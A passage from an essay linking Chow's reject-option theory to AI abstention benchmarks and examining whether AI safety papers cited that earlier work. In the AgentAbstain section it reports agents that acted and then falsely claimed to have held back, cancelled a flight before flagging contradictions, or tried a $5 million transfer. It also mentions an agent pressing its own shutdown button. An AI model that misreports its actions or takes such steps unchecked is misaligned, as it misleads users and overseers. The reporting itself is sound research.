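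The 2025 preprint does not cite Chow, but it mentions earlier work on hallucination that penalised errors, and exams that deduct marks for wrong answers, such as older versions of the American SAT. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), cites Chow's 1970 paper and calls error penalties a "classic approach". This looks like a rediscovery that was recognised later, although some of the authors may have known Chow's work in 2025 without citing it.

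The new proposal in the *Nature* version, they say, is to tell the model the penalty, and to do so in the benchmarks that developers already use. The designer of a cheque reader had to build the threshold into the machine, but a language model can read it in the question. The table shows how two small OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Instruction about scoring | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
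|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No penalty for errors | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No penalty for errors | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction, o4-mini has the higher accuracy but makes almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. A penalty of only 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score below zero, which is worse than never answering. GPT-5-mini is wrong on 57 per cent of the questions it answers.

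The *Nature* version also includes an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. With no scoring rule stated, this check lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who wanted a high place on a leaderboard would leave it out.

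The check was nevertheless worthwhile. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions, while its correct answers fell from 49 to 42 per cent. Per 100 questions, it withheld 37 more answers and avoided 30 errors, or about 1.2 withheld answers for each error avoided. This corresponds to the steep initial part of Chow's error-reject curve, where most of the rejected cases would have been errors.

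When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty in the question, the models abstained more as it rose, but they were too confident to abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check.

### Reasoning training and the urge to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: they have no known answer, rest on a false premise, have an answer that may have changed since the model was trained, depend on personal opinion, leave out necessary facts, or have an unclear intention. For example, one question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight.

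They tested 20 models, among them GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. They counted a plain "I don't know", a caveat or a request for clarification as an abstention. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

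Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. This training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which such training helps most. For these subjects, the researchers took standard problems and deleted the facts that came before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the problem anyway.

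Giving one of these models more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable problems but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. Results with o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. If so, part of the problem is in the rule for deciding when to abstain rather than in the detection of doubt, and a better rule might help without any new knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an instruction describing when to abstain increased abstention with little loss of precision, though they doubted that it would improve the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

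They suggest that the cause is the reward used in training. They examined Tülu 3, a series of models released at successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages, then fell after a stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A program that rewards only correct answers gives the model the same incentive as a right-or-wrong exam. This result supports Kalai and colleagues' account, but the comparison covers only one family of models and does not isolate the effect of the reward.

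The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a large drop but not to rank models whose scores are close.

### AgentAbstain: stopping before a task or during it

Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent can take actions, such as cancelling a flight. *AgentAbstain*, by Liu and colleagues, tests agents in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools in total. Some tools look up information, some check a condition, and others make changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

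The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is complete and consistent, and the agent should carry it out. The other differs by a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools that makes it wrong to go ahead. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the first task and abstains on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act scores at most 25 per cent.

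In 166 pairs, the agent can detect the problem from the instruction and the list of tools before it acts. In the other 97, the problem appears only after the agent starts work. The last column of the table averages the published scores of 17 models.

| Scenario | Reason to stop | When it becomes visible | Mean paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The instruction omits a necessary detail | Before | 51% |
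| Ambiguous action | The instruction could mean different actions | Before | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | The agent cannot meet every requirement | Before | 33% |
| High stakes | The action could have grave consequences | Before | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | No available tool can do the job | Before | 67% |
| Tool failure | An essential tool stops working | During | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Two sources disagree | During | 28% |
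| Emergent risk | The work reveals a danger | During | 55% |

Whether a problem appeared at the start of a task or midway did not predict its difficulty. Agents did best when they lacked the means to do the task, perhaps because a missing or broken tool is hard to overlook. They did worst when they could finish the task but had reason to doubt the result. In one case, a file's own data gave its version as 2024 while the official registry gave 2025, but an agent could write the requested briefing without resolving the difference.

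Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 59.5 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4 and GPT-5.5 with 52.5. The mean score was 45.7. On average, the models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 per cent of those where they should have stopped. A model that completed the first task of a pair was no more likely to stop on the second and, if anything, was slightly less likely to.

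Newer models were better at abstaining in some families and worse in others. From one generation to the next, the share of correct abstentions rose by 13 percentage points in the Claude family and 22 in the Gemini family. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later models completed more tasks but abstained correctly on fewer.

The agents were also no more careful when a mistake would change something. They stopped correctly on 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved making changes and on 61.8 per cent of tasks that only involved finding information. Under Chow's rule, a machine should hand over more cases when an error would cause a larger loss. Liu and colleagues found no sign that the agents did this, although the tasks did not include explicit penalties, as Kalai and colleagues' questions did.

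Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which an agent should have abstained into four outcomes:

- In 59.9 per cent, the agent held back and told the user so.
- In 19.7 per cent, it went ahead and did not object.
- In 17.8 per cent, it took no harmful action but gave no clear refusal or question either.
- In 2.6 per cent, or 115 runs, it acted and then claimed to have held back.

An agent that stops silently declines the task without handing it over, whereas Rabinow's reader switched on the clerk's typewriter. False claims that nothing happened are rarer but more dangerous, because a user who believes them has no reason to undo the change. GPT-5.1 made such claims in about one in ten of the runs where it should not have made a change.

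Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When a problem appeared partway through a task, 74 per cent of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

Each model attempted each task once, and each scenario has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a single model's score on one scenario could easily be off by 15 points. The averages across models are steadier. Language models generated the environments and tasks, but each of three human reviewers judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed.

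### Asking about what the instructions leave out

*AgentAbstain* accepts either a refusal or a question, but HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, requires a question because the agent cannot finish without the answer. It has 150 programming tasks and 150 tasks that require writing a database query in SQL. Each task contains three to five missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictions. For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is.

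Most gaps become visible only when the agent explores the database or the code. Trinh and colleagues checked this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the written SQL tasks without access to the databases. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The table compares each model's pass rate when it had all the information with its pass rate when it had to ask. A model passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

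| Model | SQL: all information | SQL: had to ask | SQL: gaps found | Code: all information | Code: had to ask | Code: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

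The large fall in pass rates exaggerates how rarely the agents asked, because one missed gap is enough to fail a task, just as one unread character was enough to reject a line of a wage report. An agent that finds each gap with a probability of 61 per cent, independently of the others, will find all four gaps in a task only 14 per cent of the time. The share of gaps found is a better measure of judgement, but it is also low, with no model finding even two-fifths of the gaps in the programming tasks.

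The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro found many gaps in the SQL tasks, but only 36 per cent of its questions on those tasks were about a real gap. Some agents recognised that they were uncertain and still made the error.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding it for finding gaps and for keeping its questions relevant. It asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on one kind of task also helped with the other. Together with the Tülu results, this suggests that training can increase or decrease abstention, depending on what it rewards.

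KnowNo, a robot planner that Ren and colleagues presented in 2023, leaves the language model unchanged. The model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability, and KnowNo discards the steps below a threshold. If one step remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might ask whether the person means the plastic bowl or the metal one. KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction on held-out tasks, so that the right step stays on the list with a probability the designer chooses. As with other conformal methods, this requires new tasks to resemble the held-out ones.

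In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when a language model should abstain. Liu and colleagues also cite tests of robots that must decide whether to follow an instruction or answer a question about their surroundings. Since KnowNo, benchmarks such as HiL-Bench and *AgentAbstain* have added problems that an agent discovers partway through a job, but they measure the agent's own judgement and do not test a threshold set for a chosen error rate.

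### One score or a whole curve

A bank buying a cheque reader wanted to know its error rate and reject rate, and could ask how each would change at a different threshold. Tests of language models seldom provide all of this information.

| Study | Main score | Does needless abstaining or asking lower the score? | How much of the error-reject trade-off it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, *Nature* version | Correct answers minus a penalty for errors | Yes | Four stated penalties |
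| Kirichenko and colleagues | Share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains | No, but they also report precision | One point for each set-up |
| Liu and colleagues | Share of pairs with both tasks right | Yes | One point for each model |
| Trinh and colleagues | Pass rate and Ask-F1 | Only Ask-F1 | One point for each model |

Kalai and colleagues come closest to Chow's approach, because they vary the penalty and observe how the model responds. They also report the share of questions left unanswered, which gives the coverage. Four penalties are too few to draw a full curve, but enough to show that a model is overconfident when the penalty is high.

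Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that concern a real gap and the share of gaps that the agent asks about. An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and finds four gaps out of five, it scores only 14.5 per cent. But Ask-F1 weighs missed gaps against needless questions in the same way for every task, whatever the consequences of each. In a task with four gaps, an agent that asks two questions, both relevant, and misses the other two gaps has an Ask-F1 of 67 per cent. So does an agent that asks eight questions, four of them needless, and finds every gap. Yet the first agent is bound to fail the task, while the second has everything it needs. Most employers would accept four needless questions to get a working program, but they might not if an engineer had to be woken at night to answer each one.

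Paired accuracy hides a similar choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same score, but Gemini passed 90.5 per cent of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4 per cent of the tasks where it should have stopped. Claude passed 76.5 and 79.0 per cent respectively. If the two kinds of task are equally common, Claude is the better choice whenever failing to stop is even slightly worse than failing to complete a good task. If only one task in 50 calls for stopping, failing to stop has to be about 50 times as bad for Claude to be the better choice. A buyer cannot choose between the agents from a single score, because the answer depends on the buyer's losses from each kind of failure and on how often the agent will meet a task it should not complete.

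### From the benchmark to everyday use

None of these studies checked whether the models with high scores also stopped or asked at the right times in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues link silent guessing to reports that more than 90 per cent of companies' pilot projects with agents fail, but HiL-Bench does not test that link, and pilots can fail for many other reasons.

There is good evidence that abstention depends on the instructions as well as the model. GPT-5-mini left 63.2 per cent of SimpleQA questions unanswered when the prompt did not mention scoring, and 1.5 per cent when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. A score measured under one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour under another. A test that states a confidence threshold measures whether a model can follow it, not which threshold the model would apply when none is given, and Kalai and colleagues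 acknowledge that users seldom state one. The software around the model may also affect abstention, although Liu and colleagues found that changing it for four models did not remove the gap in abstention between open-weight and closed models.

The benchmarks also differ from everyday use in their mix of tasks. Half the tasks in *AgentAbstain* require the agent to stop, and every task in HiL-Bench has at least three gaps, whereas most everyday requests are probably complete enough to carry out. An agent that asked a needless question on a tenth of its tasks would lower its score only slightly on either benchmark. But at a thousand tasks a day, it would interrupt people about a hundred times, and they might start to approve its requests without reading them.

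The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Companies have since released stronger ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, which were used in the emergency-diagnosis study. I would not assume that the gap has closed in the newer models or that it remains. Liu and colleagues found large gains in two model families and losses in two others, and the training experiments indicate that the result depends on what developers reward.

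Companies that run agents could learn a good deal from their own records. The questions an agent asks are easy to count, as rejected characters were, but the errors it makes without asking are harder to find. To find them, companies could adapt the Social Security Administration's practice of having people process 1 per cent of the data by hand. A reviewer could check a random sample of the tasks an agent completed without asking a question to see whether it should have asked one.

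## Reference lists: which AI safety papers cited the earlier work

Reference lists offer a direct way to check whether AI safety papers acknowledged the earlier work on rejection.

### Eight names and nine documents

The search covers eight names: Chow, Hellman and Dubuisson for the early theory of rejection; Herbei and Bartlett for the statistics of the 2000s; El-Yaniv for selective classification; Cortes for classifiers trained with a separate rejector; and Li, first author of the KWIK paper. A paper that drew on this theory would probably cite at least one of them.

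Two of the nine documents concern shutdown: the corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues and the off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Two more are research agendas from 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The fifth is an online entry explaining a problem that both agendas raise.

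Three more come from Benjamin Plaut and his co-authors at Berkeley. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first called their paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* and later renamed it *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) first called theirs *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* and later renamed it *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The third is the paper on abstention by Liaw and Plaut. The last document is *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016). It is about translating English questions into formal queries, and it belongs here because both agendas cite it.

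A matching surname in a reference list does not prove that a paper cited the earlier work. "Cortes" appears in Taylor and colleagues' list, but only as an editor of conference proceedings. A missing citation also does not prove that a paper's writers were unaware of the work. *Avoiding Catastrophe* does not cite the off-switch paper, although Stuart Russell is an author of both.

| Document | Searched authors it cites | Other fields it draws on |
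|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues (2015) | None | Decision theory, philosophy |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) | None | Economics of contracts, models of assistance |
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Li (KWIK) | Anomaly detection, econometrics |
| Taylor and colleagues (2016) | Li (KWIK) | Active learning, conformal prediction |
| Online entry (undated) | None; it has no reference list | Queries to an oracle |
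| Khani and colleagues (2016) | Chow | Active learning, language processing |
| Plaut and colleagues, *Avoiding Catastrophe* (later version) | None | Online learning, active learning |
| Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning* (latest version) | Cortes, Li (KWIK) | Reinforcement learning |
| Liaw and Plaut (2026) | None | Bandit problems, safe exploration |

The entry for *Safe Learning* is based only on the paper's discussion of related work, so the paper may mention Chow elsewhere. The entries for the other papers are based on their full reference lists.

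Only one paper in the table cites Chow, and it is about language processing. But three of the eight safety documents cite KWIK, so AI safety researchers did cite some earlier work on abstention. The missing work is the research that began with character recognition and assigned a penalty to each rejection.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Amodei and colleagues discuss five ways in which learning systems could cause accidents, often using a cleaning robot as an example. One is distribution shift. They want a system that often does well on unfamiliar data and also "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Among other things, they worry that a medical classifier could be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for human inspection.

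A cheque reader with a reject option does much of this, but the agenda's 170 references include none of the seven names from rejection theory. Amodei and colleagues suggest anomaly detection, hypothesis testing and transfer learning for detecting unfamiliar data. They also recommend econometrics, because economists have methods for estimating one relationship without modelling everything else. For example, an economist can estimate how an outcome depends on several inputs by assuming only that the noise averages zero for every input. The estimate can still hold if the inputs later change. The agenda does draw on old work from other fields, including econometric papers from 1949 and 1950 and a statistical paper from 1923.

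They cite KWIK twice, the second time among methods that assume a well-specified model (the realizability assumption again). They object that real models are often misspecified.

The agenda comes very close to Chow's 1970 paper where Amodei and colleagues recommend unsupervised risk estimation, which means estimating a model's error rate on new data without knowing the correct labels. They credit the idea to a 2010 paper by Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian. Forty years before that paper, Chow had proposed a way to estimate a character reader's error rate without labels, by counting the rejects at several thresholds.

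Chow's paper would have given the agenda a precedent and a warning, but its method probably would not have solved the agenda's problem. The method needs accurate posterior probabilities, which a classifier tends to lose when the data change. The newer methods rely on other assumptions instead, for example that different parts of the data give independent evidence about the errors.

The agenda also raises practical problems that organisations with reading machines had already faced. An agent that checks risky actions with a person may need to ask too often, or may act too fast for anyone to judge its actions. It also needs something safe to do while it waits, according to Amodei and colleagues. Rabinow's reader could stop the paper, and the Social Security Administration's machine could mark the line and continue. A helicopter can't wait as simply, so Amodei and colleagues suggest letting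 it explore only at heights from which a person or a backup controller could still rescue it.

### Why MIRI found the existing methods insufficient

Taylor and colleagues call their version of the problem "inductive ambiguity identification". They illustrate it with an old parable about a neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network had learned to detect brightness, because all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days. They also report a similar case from Tom Dietterich's laboratory, where a classifier identified types of bug from the size of the bubbles in microscope slides, because the laboratory had prepared the slides for different types on different days.

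A good system would notice that it had never seen an American tank in the sun and ask about one. Taylor and colleagues considered several methods for this.

| Method | How it could detect the ambiguity | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian classifiers | They stay uncertain about whether brightness matters | The designer must include the right variables, which is hard in practice |
| Active learning | The learner asks for a label that separates its remaining hypotheses | Most versions need very simple hypotheses, or test data like the training data |
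| Conformal prediction | It returns both labels for a doubtful picture | It needs nearly the same assumption about the data, and being right 95 per cent of the time is too little |
| KWIK | It answers "don't know" when hypotheses disagree | Efficient algorithms exist only for simple hypotheses, and one hypothesis must be right |
| Agnostic KWIK | It allows every hypothesis to be somewhat wrong | The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions |

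Ordinary neural networks were not on the list of candidates because they are often overconfident. But Taylor and colleagues saw progress in using dropout to measure uncertainty, a technique Leibig and colleagues later applied to photographs of the eye.

The objection to active learning includes a case that no cheque reader faced, in which the system's own behaviour changes the data. If the Soviet army learns that the classifier is in use, it may disguise its tanks, as spammers already disguised their messages to get past spam filters.

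Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and they cited KWIK as a precedent. They do not discuss Chow's rule, but their objection to conformal prediction would also apply to it. With a reject cost of 0.01, Chow's rule accepts a character that has a 0.9 per cent chance of being wrong. That is sensible for a bank that can correct the account afterwards, but Taylor and colleagues had in mind systems for which a single error could be a disaster.

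Chow's rule would also have missed the error in the parable. The network had separated its training pictures perfectly by brightness, so it would probably have labelled a sunlit American tank "Soviet" with high confidence. A novelty test might not have helped either, since the picture would combine familiar things, a tank and sunshine, in a new way. A method can detect the conflict only if it considers both explanations of the training data, brightness and the type of tank.

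This is why Taylor and colleagues mostly discuss learners that maintain a set of hypotheses. They also suggest a system with a single probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. It might be enough for this distribution to be a mixture that gives some weight to a good hypothesis, and no hypothesis would need to be exactly right. Computing with the full distribution would be impractical, so the system would need good approximations.

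The online entry also starts from the tank parable. It compares the problem to one that computer scientists have studied in many forms, in which a learner asks an oracle to classify examples and tries to find the boundary of a concept with as few questions as possible, but it doubts that the two problems are the same. A learner that has already settled on brightness might show the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the patterns are for, says that none of them is a tank, and the learner concludes that only very bright pictures show tanks. It has found its boundary efficiently without discovering that the boundary is in the wrong place.

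The active learner that Taylor and colleagues describe would avoid this if "tank type" were still among its hypotheses, because it would choose a picture for which the two explanations predict different labels. So the doubt applies mainly to learners that never considered the right explanation or dropped it too early. This problem of a missing true hypothesis was also one of MIRI's main objections to KWIK.

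### One step from Chow

Both agendas cite a paper by Khani and colleagues, which cites Chow's 1970 paper. One would expect this kind of indirect link if the reject option had influenced AI safety, so it matters what each agenda took from the Khani paper.

Khani and colleagues built a system that translates questions such as "what river runs through the most states" into formal queries. It gives a translation only if every mapping consistent with its training examples leads to the same result, and otherwise returns "don't know". They trained it on 600 questions from a standard set about US geography and tested it on the other 280. It fully translated 59 per cent of the test questions and made no errors. The best existing system had a precision and recall of 91.1 per cent.

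On 280 questions, the existing system would therefore get about 25 wrong, and the new one would leave about 115 unanswered. That is between four and five rejections for each error avoided, a small drawback if errors are serious. The comparison is rough, because the older systems relied on more hand-designed features. Khani and colleagues suggest that in critical applications their system could act as a first filter, with people handling the questions it declines.

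They also used artificial data to compare unanimity with a threshold. The threshold method estimates how many times each symbol should occur in the output, and outputs "don't know" if an estimate is too far from a whole number. With the least favourable training samples, it could fall short of perfect precision whatever the threshold. The unanimous system never made an error, even when the researchers corrupted some of the training outputs, but it answered fewer questions as the corruption increased.

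Khani and colleagues call Chow's paper and two later ones "classic work on learning classifiers that can abstain". They say their own work differs because it produces structured outputs, not single classes, and lets an adversary choose the data. They do not cite KWIK, although it uses much the same agreement test. They trace the idea behind the test to research from the 1970s on keeping every hypothesis that fits the data, and to a 2007 paper by Steve Hanneke on active learning.

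Both agendas cite this paper, but neither took Chow's rule from it. Amodei and colleagues cite it as recent progress on identifying which part of a complicated output a model is uncertain about, so that the system can ask about that part. Taylor and colleagues cite it when explaining that KWIK's guarantees require a correct hypothesis. Readers who followed either reference would have found Chow mentioned only in a short passage contrasting his work with the new method.

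The two groups of researchers were also connected through Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and had written a paper on unsupervised risk estimation with Percy Liang, a co-author of the unanimous-prediction paper. Both papers appeared in June 2016, and *Concrete Problems* cites the unanimous-prediction paper under a slightly different title, which suggests that Steinhardt and his co-authors knew the work before the final version. In the unanimous-prediction paper, Khani and colleagues thank the Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety research, for an award. So by 2016 at least one project with money from an AI safety funder had cited Chow, although its subject was language.

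These reference lists include Hanneke's work on active learning more often than Chow's work on rejection. Taylor and colleagues cite Hanneke, and so does the later version of *Avoiding Catastrophe*. Hanneke's work deals with the region where the hypotheses that fit the data still disagree, which is where a KWIK learner outputs "don't know". Judging by these lists, the idea that an agent should ask when it is unsure reached AI safety through the theory of learning from queries rather than the theory of rejection.

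### The papers on shutdown

Soares and colleagues cite only eight works, including the founding text of game theory, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, and a 1981 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis had criticised a theory of choice for recommending that people "manage the news", meaning that they act to receive good news even if the act does not make the news better. Soares and colleagues use this idea to describe the agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button when a coin lands tails. None of the eight works is about classifiers or learners that ask for help, which is unsurprising because the paper is about incentives to interfere with a button, and Chow's rule does not address interference.

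The gap is more striking in the off-switch paper, because its main theorem becomes Chow's rule once a penalty for asking is added. Its 13 references include none of the searched names. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game with economic models in which a company sets wages to make an employee act in the company's interest. They point out that the employee has interests of their own, whereas the robot is meant to pursue only the human's goals and goes wrong because nobody can specify those goals completely. They therefore cite an economist's work on contracts that cannot cover every eventuality. They also discuss a 2014 model by Fern and colleagues in which a digital assistant works out a user's hidden goal and helps to achieve it.

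They compare their central argument to the theorem that information never has negative expected value, but cite no source for it. The theorem comes from decision theory, which also underlies Chow's rule. If both lines of work descend from decision theory, the reference list does not show it, probably because the theorem was too familiar to need a citation. Reference lists are therefore poor evidence for or against a shared origin in textbook knowledge.

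### The Berkeley papers and their revisions

The first version of *Avoiding Catastrophe*, from 2024, did not discuss rejection or KWIK. Plaut and colleagues compared their model with safe reinforcement learning and with contextual bandits, in which a learner sees a situation, chooses an action and gets an immediate payoff. Their precedents for multiplying payoffs instead of adding them came from economics. One was Nash welfare, which multiplies different people's utilities, so a single zero makes the result zero. Another was the growth of a gambler's wealth over repeated bets.

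The later version cites a wider range of work, including a survey of methods for detecting unfamiliar data, studies from psychology and education on how people transfer what they have learned, and a geometry paper from 1901. Its reference list still includes none of the eight names, although its algorithm resembles distance rejection.

The second paper changed more between versions. In the one titled *Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues group earlier research by how it avoids the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They discuss the work on mentors by Kosoy and by Cohen and Hutter, but their survey of prior work in the body of the paper doesn't mention KWIK or abstention.

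The latest version, *Safe Learning*, cites inverse reward design, KWIK and a 2018 paper by Cortes and colleagues in one sentence. The 2018 paper is almost certainly the conference version of *Online Learning with Abstention*, which had already explained how KWIK relates to a learner that is penalised for abstaining. In inverse reward design, which comes from the same Berkeley researchers as the off-switch game, a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and so has reason to be careful in unfamiliar conditions. The sentence citing all three connects the theory of abstention with AI safety more directly than anything in the two agendas. It shows that Plaut and his co-authors recognised a similarity, but not that they had started from the older theory.

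Liaw and Plaut do not cite Chow, even though "abstention" is in their title. They also do not cite KWIK, which would have made a useful contrast with their own model. They mention two recent papers on abstention, by Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020) and by Yang and colleagues (2024). They call this work complementary but say that it does not deal with irreparable errors, because it assumes that rewards have a lower limit.

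The AI safety papers' reference lists give more space to research on agents with a safe fallback action than to work on reject options. For example, a learner may try new options only while its total reward stays above what a trusted default would have earned. In this research, abstaining means choosing an action whose result is known to be safe. A character reader that rejects a digit has not chosen a safe answer, because the digit still has to be entered in the account.

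Plaut is an author of all three papers. The first cites none of the names searched for, the second cites Cortes and KWIK, and the third cites recent work on abstention but neither Cortes nor KWIK. Unless the sentence in *Safe Learning* is newer than the paper with Liaw, he knew of KWIK and left it out of that paper.

A search of first versions would also have missed two citations, because *Safe Learning* cited KWIK and Kalai and colleagues cited Chow only in later versions. In both cases, the citation appeared after the authors had worked out their own argument, which is consistent with rediscovery but does not prove it.

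### Citations in the other direction

Researchers who work on rejection have seldom cited AI safety work either. The clinical papers by Leibig, Kompa, Dvijotham and their colleagues do not engage with it, and Khani and colleagues cite no AI safety papers, despite the source of their award.

The main exception is Madras and colleagues, who cited work on both reject options and AI safety in 2017. They had reason to consult both because they were interested in people who make biased or inconsistent decisions, and a machine that defers to such people needs a model of how they decide. The off-switch game raises the same issue when the human is irrational.

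Some individuals also connect the two fields. Eric Nalisnick, a machine-learning researcher, works on learning to defer and has lectured on the off-switch problem. Andrew Critch co-wrote the MIRI agenda that discussed KWIK, and four years later he and David Krueger cited the 2002 model of "transfer of control" between software agents and people working in teams. Research on such teams is a third place where safety researchers could have found a theory of handing over decisions.

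Work on language-model agents now cites the older theory more readily, as Lin and colleagues and *Removable Defects* did in 2026. Designers of these agents must decide how often to interrupt a user, whose patience is limited much like a clerk's time.

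## Explanations for the missing citations

Six explanations could account for the gaps in the reference lists. More than one may be true, but each leads to a prediction that can be checked against the lists.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The problems differ | Safety papers omit Chow where his rule would not help them and cite him where it would |
| Independent discovery | Safety researchers reach old results by their own route and acknowledge them late or never |
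| Different vocabulary | Safety papers that share words with reject-option research cite it more often |
| Separate venues and training | Safety researchers close to mainstream machine learning cite Chow, and outsiders do not |
| A habit of citing recent work | Safety papers omit old work from every field but cite recent work on rejection |
| Absorption into common knowledge | Writers use Chow's rule as a familiar fact without giving a reference |

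### Different problems

The explanation that there was nothing to cite fits the corrigibility paper best, since Chow's rule does not deal with interference. Taylor and colleagues also had a reason to look elsewhere, because they wanted a system that eventually makes no significant mistakes.

But that reason should have led Taylor and colleagues to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 learner for selective classification, which avoids errors by much the same agreement test as KWIK. They cited KWIK but not El-Yaniv. Researchers within machine learning can see the connection, since *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) reviews KWIK and selective classification together.

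The explanation also fails for the off-switch paper, whose main theorem becomes Chow's rule once asking carries a penalty, and for the passage in *Concrete Problems* about estimating errors without labels. Chow would have been relevant to cite in both.

### Independent discovery

Researchers often make the same discovery without knowing of each other. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert K. Merton called such cases "multiples". The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 in 1922. Merton thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people pay attention to the problem. He noted that people, including Comte, Engels and Einstein, had repeatedly rediscovered this idea too.

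Chow's rule is a good candidate for independent rediscovery. Deriving it requires only comparing expected losses, which any student of decision theory learns to do. By the 2010s, researchers had a new reason to make that comparison, because they expected machines to start acting on their own.

The best-documented case is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, who published Chow's threshold in 2025 without citing him and added the citation in 2026. "The Off-Switch Game" fits the same pattern, since it derives its theorem from the value of information and uses none of Chow's terms.

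Merton's theory is hard to refute, however. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Anyone who accepts this can count repeated discoveries as confirmation and treat the rest as exceptions. The theory also explains only why an idea appears twice, not why years can pass before anyone points out the match.

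### Different vocabulary

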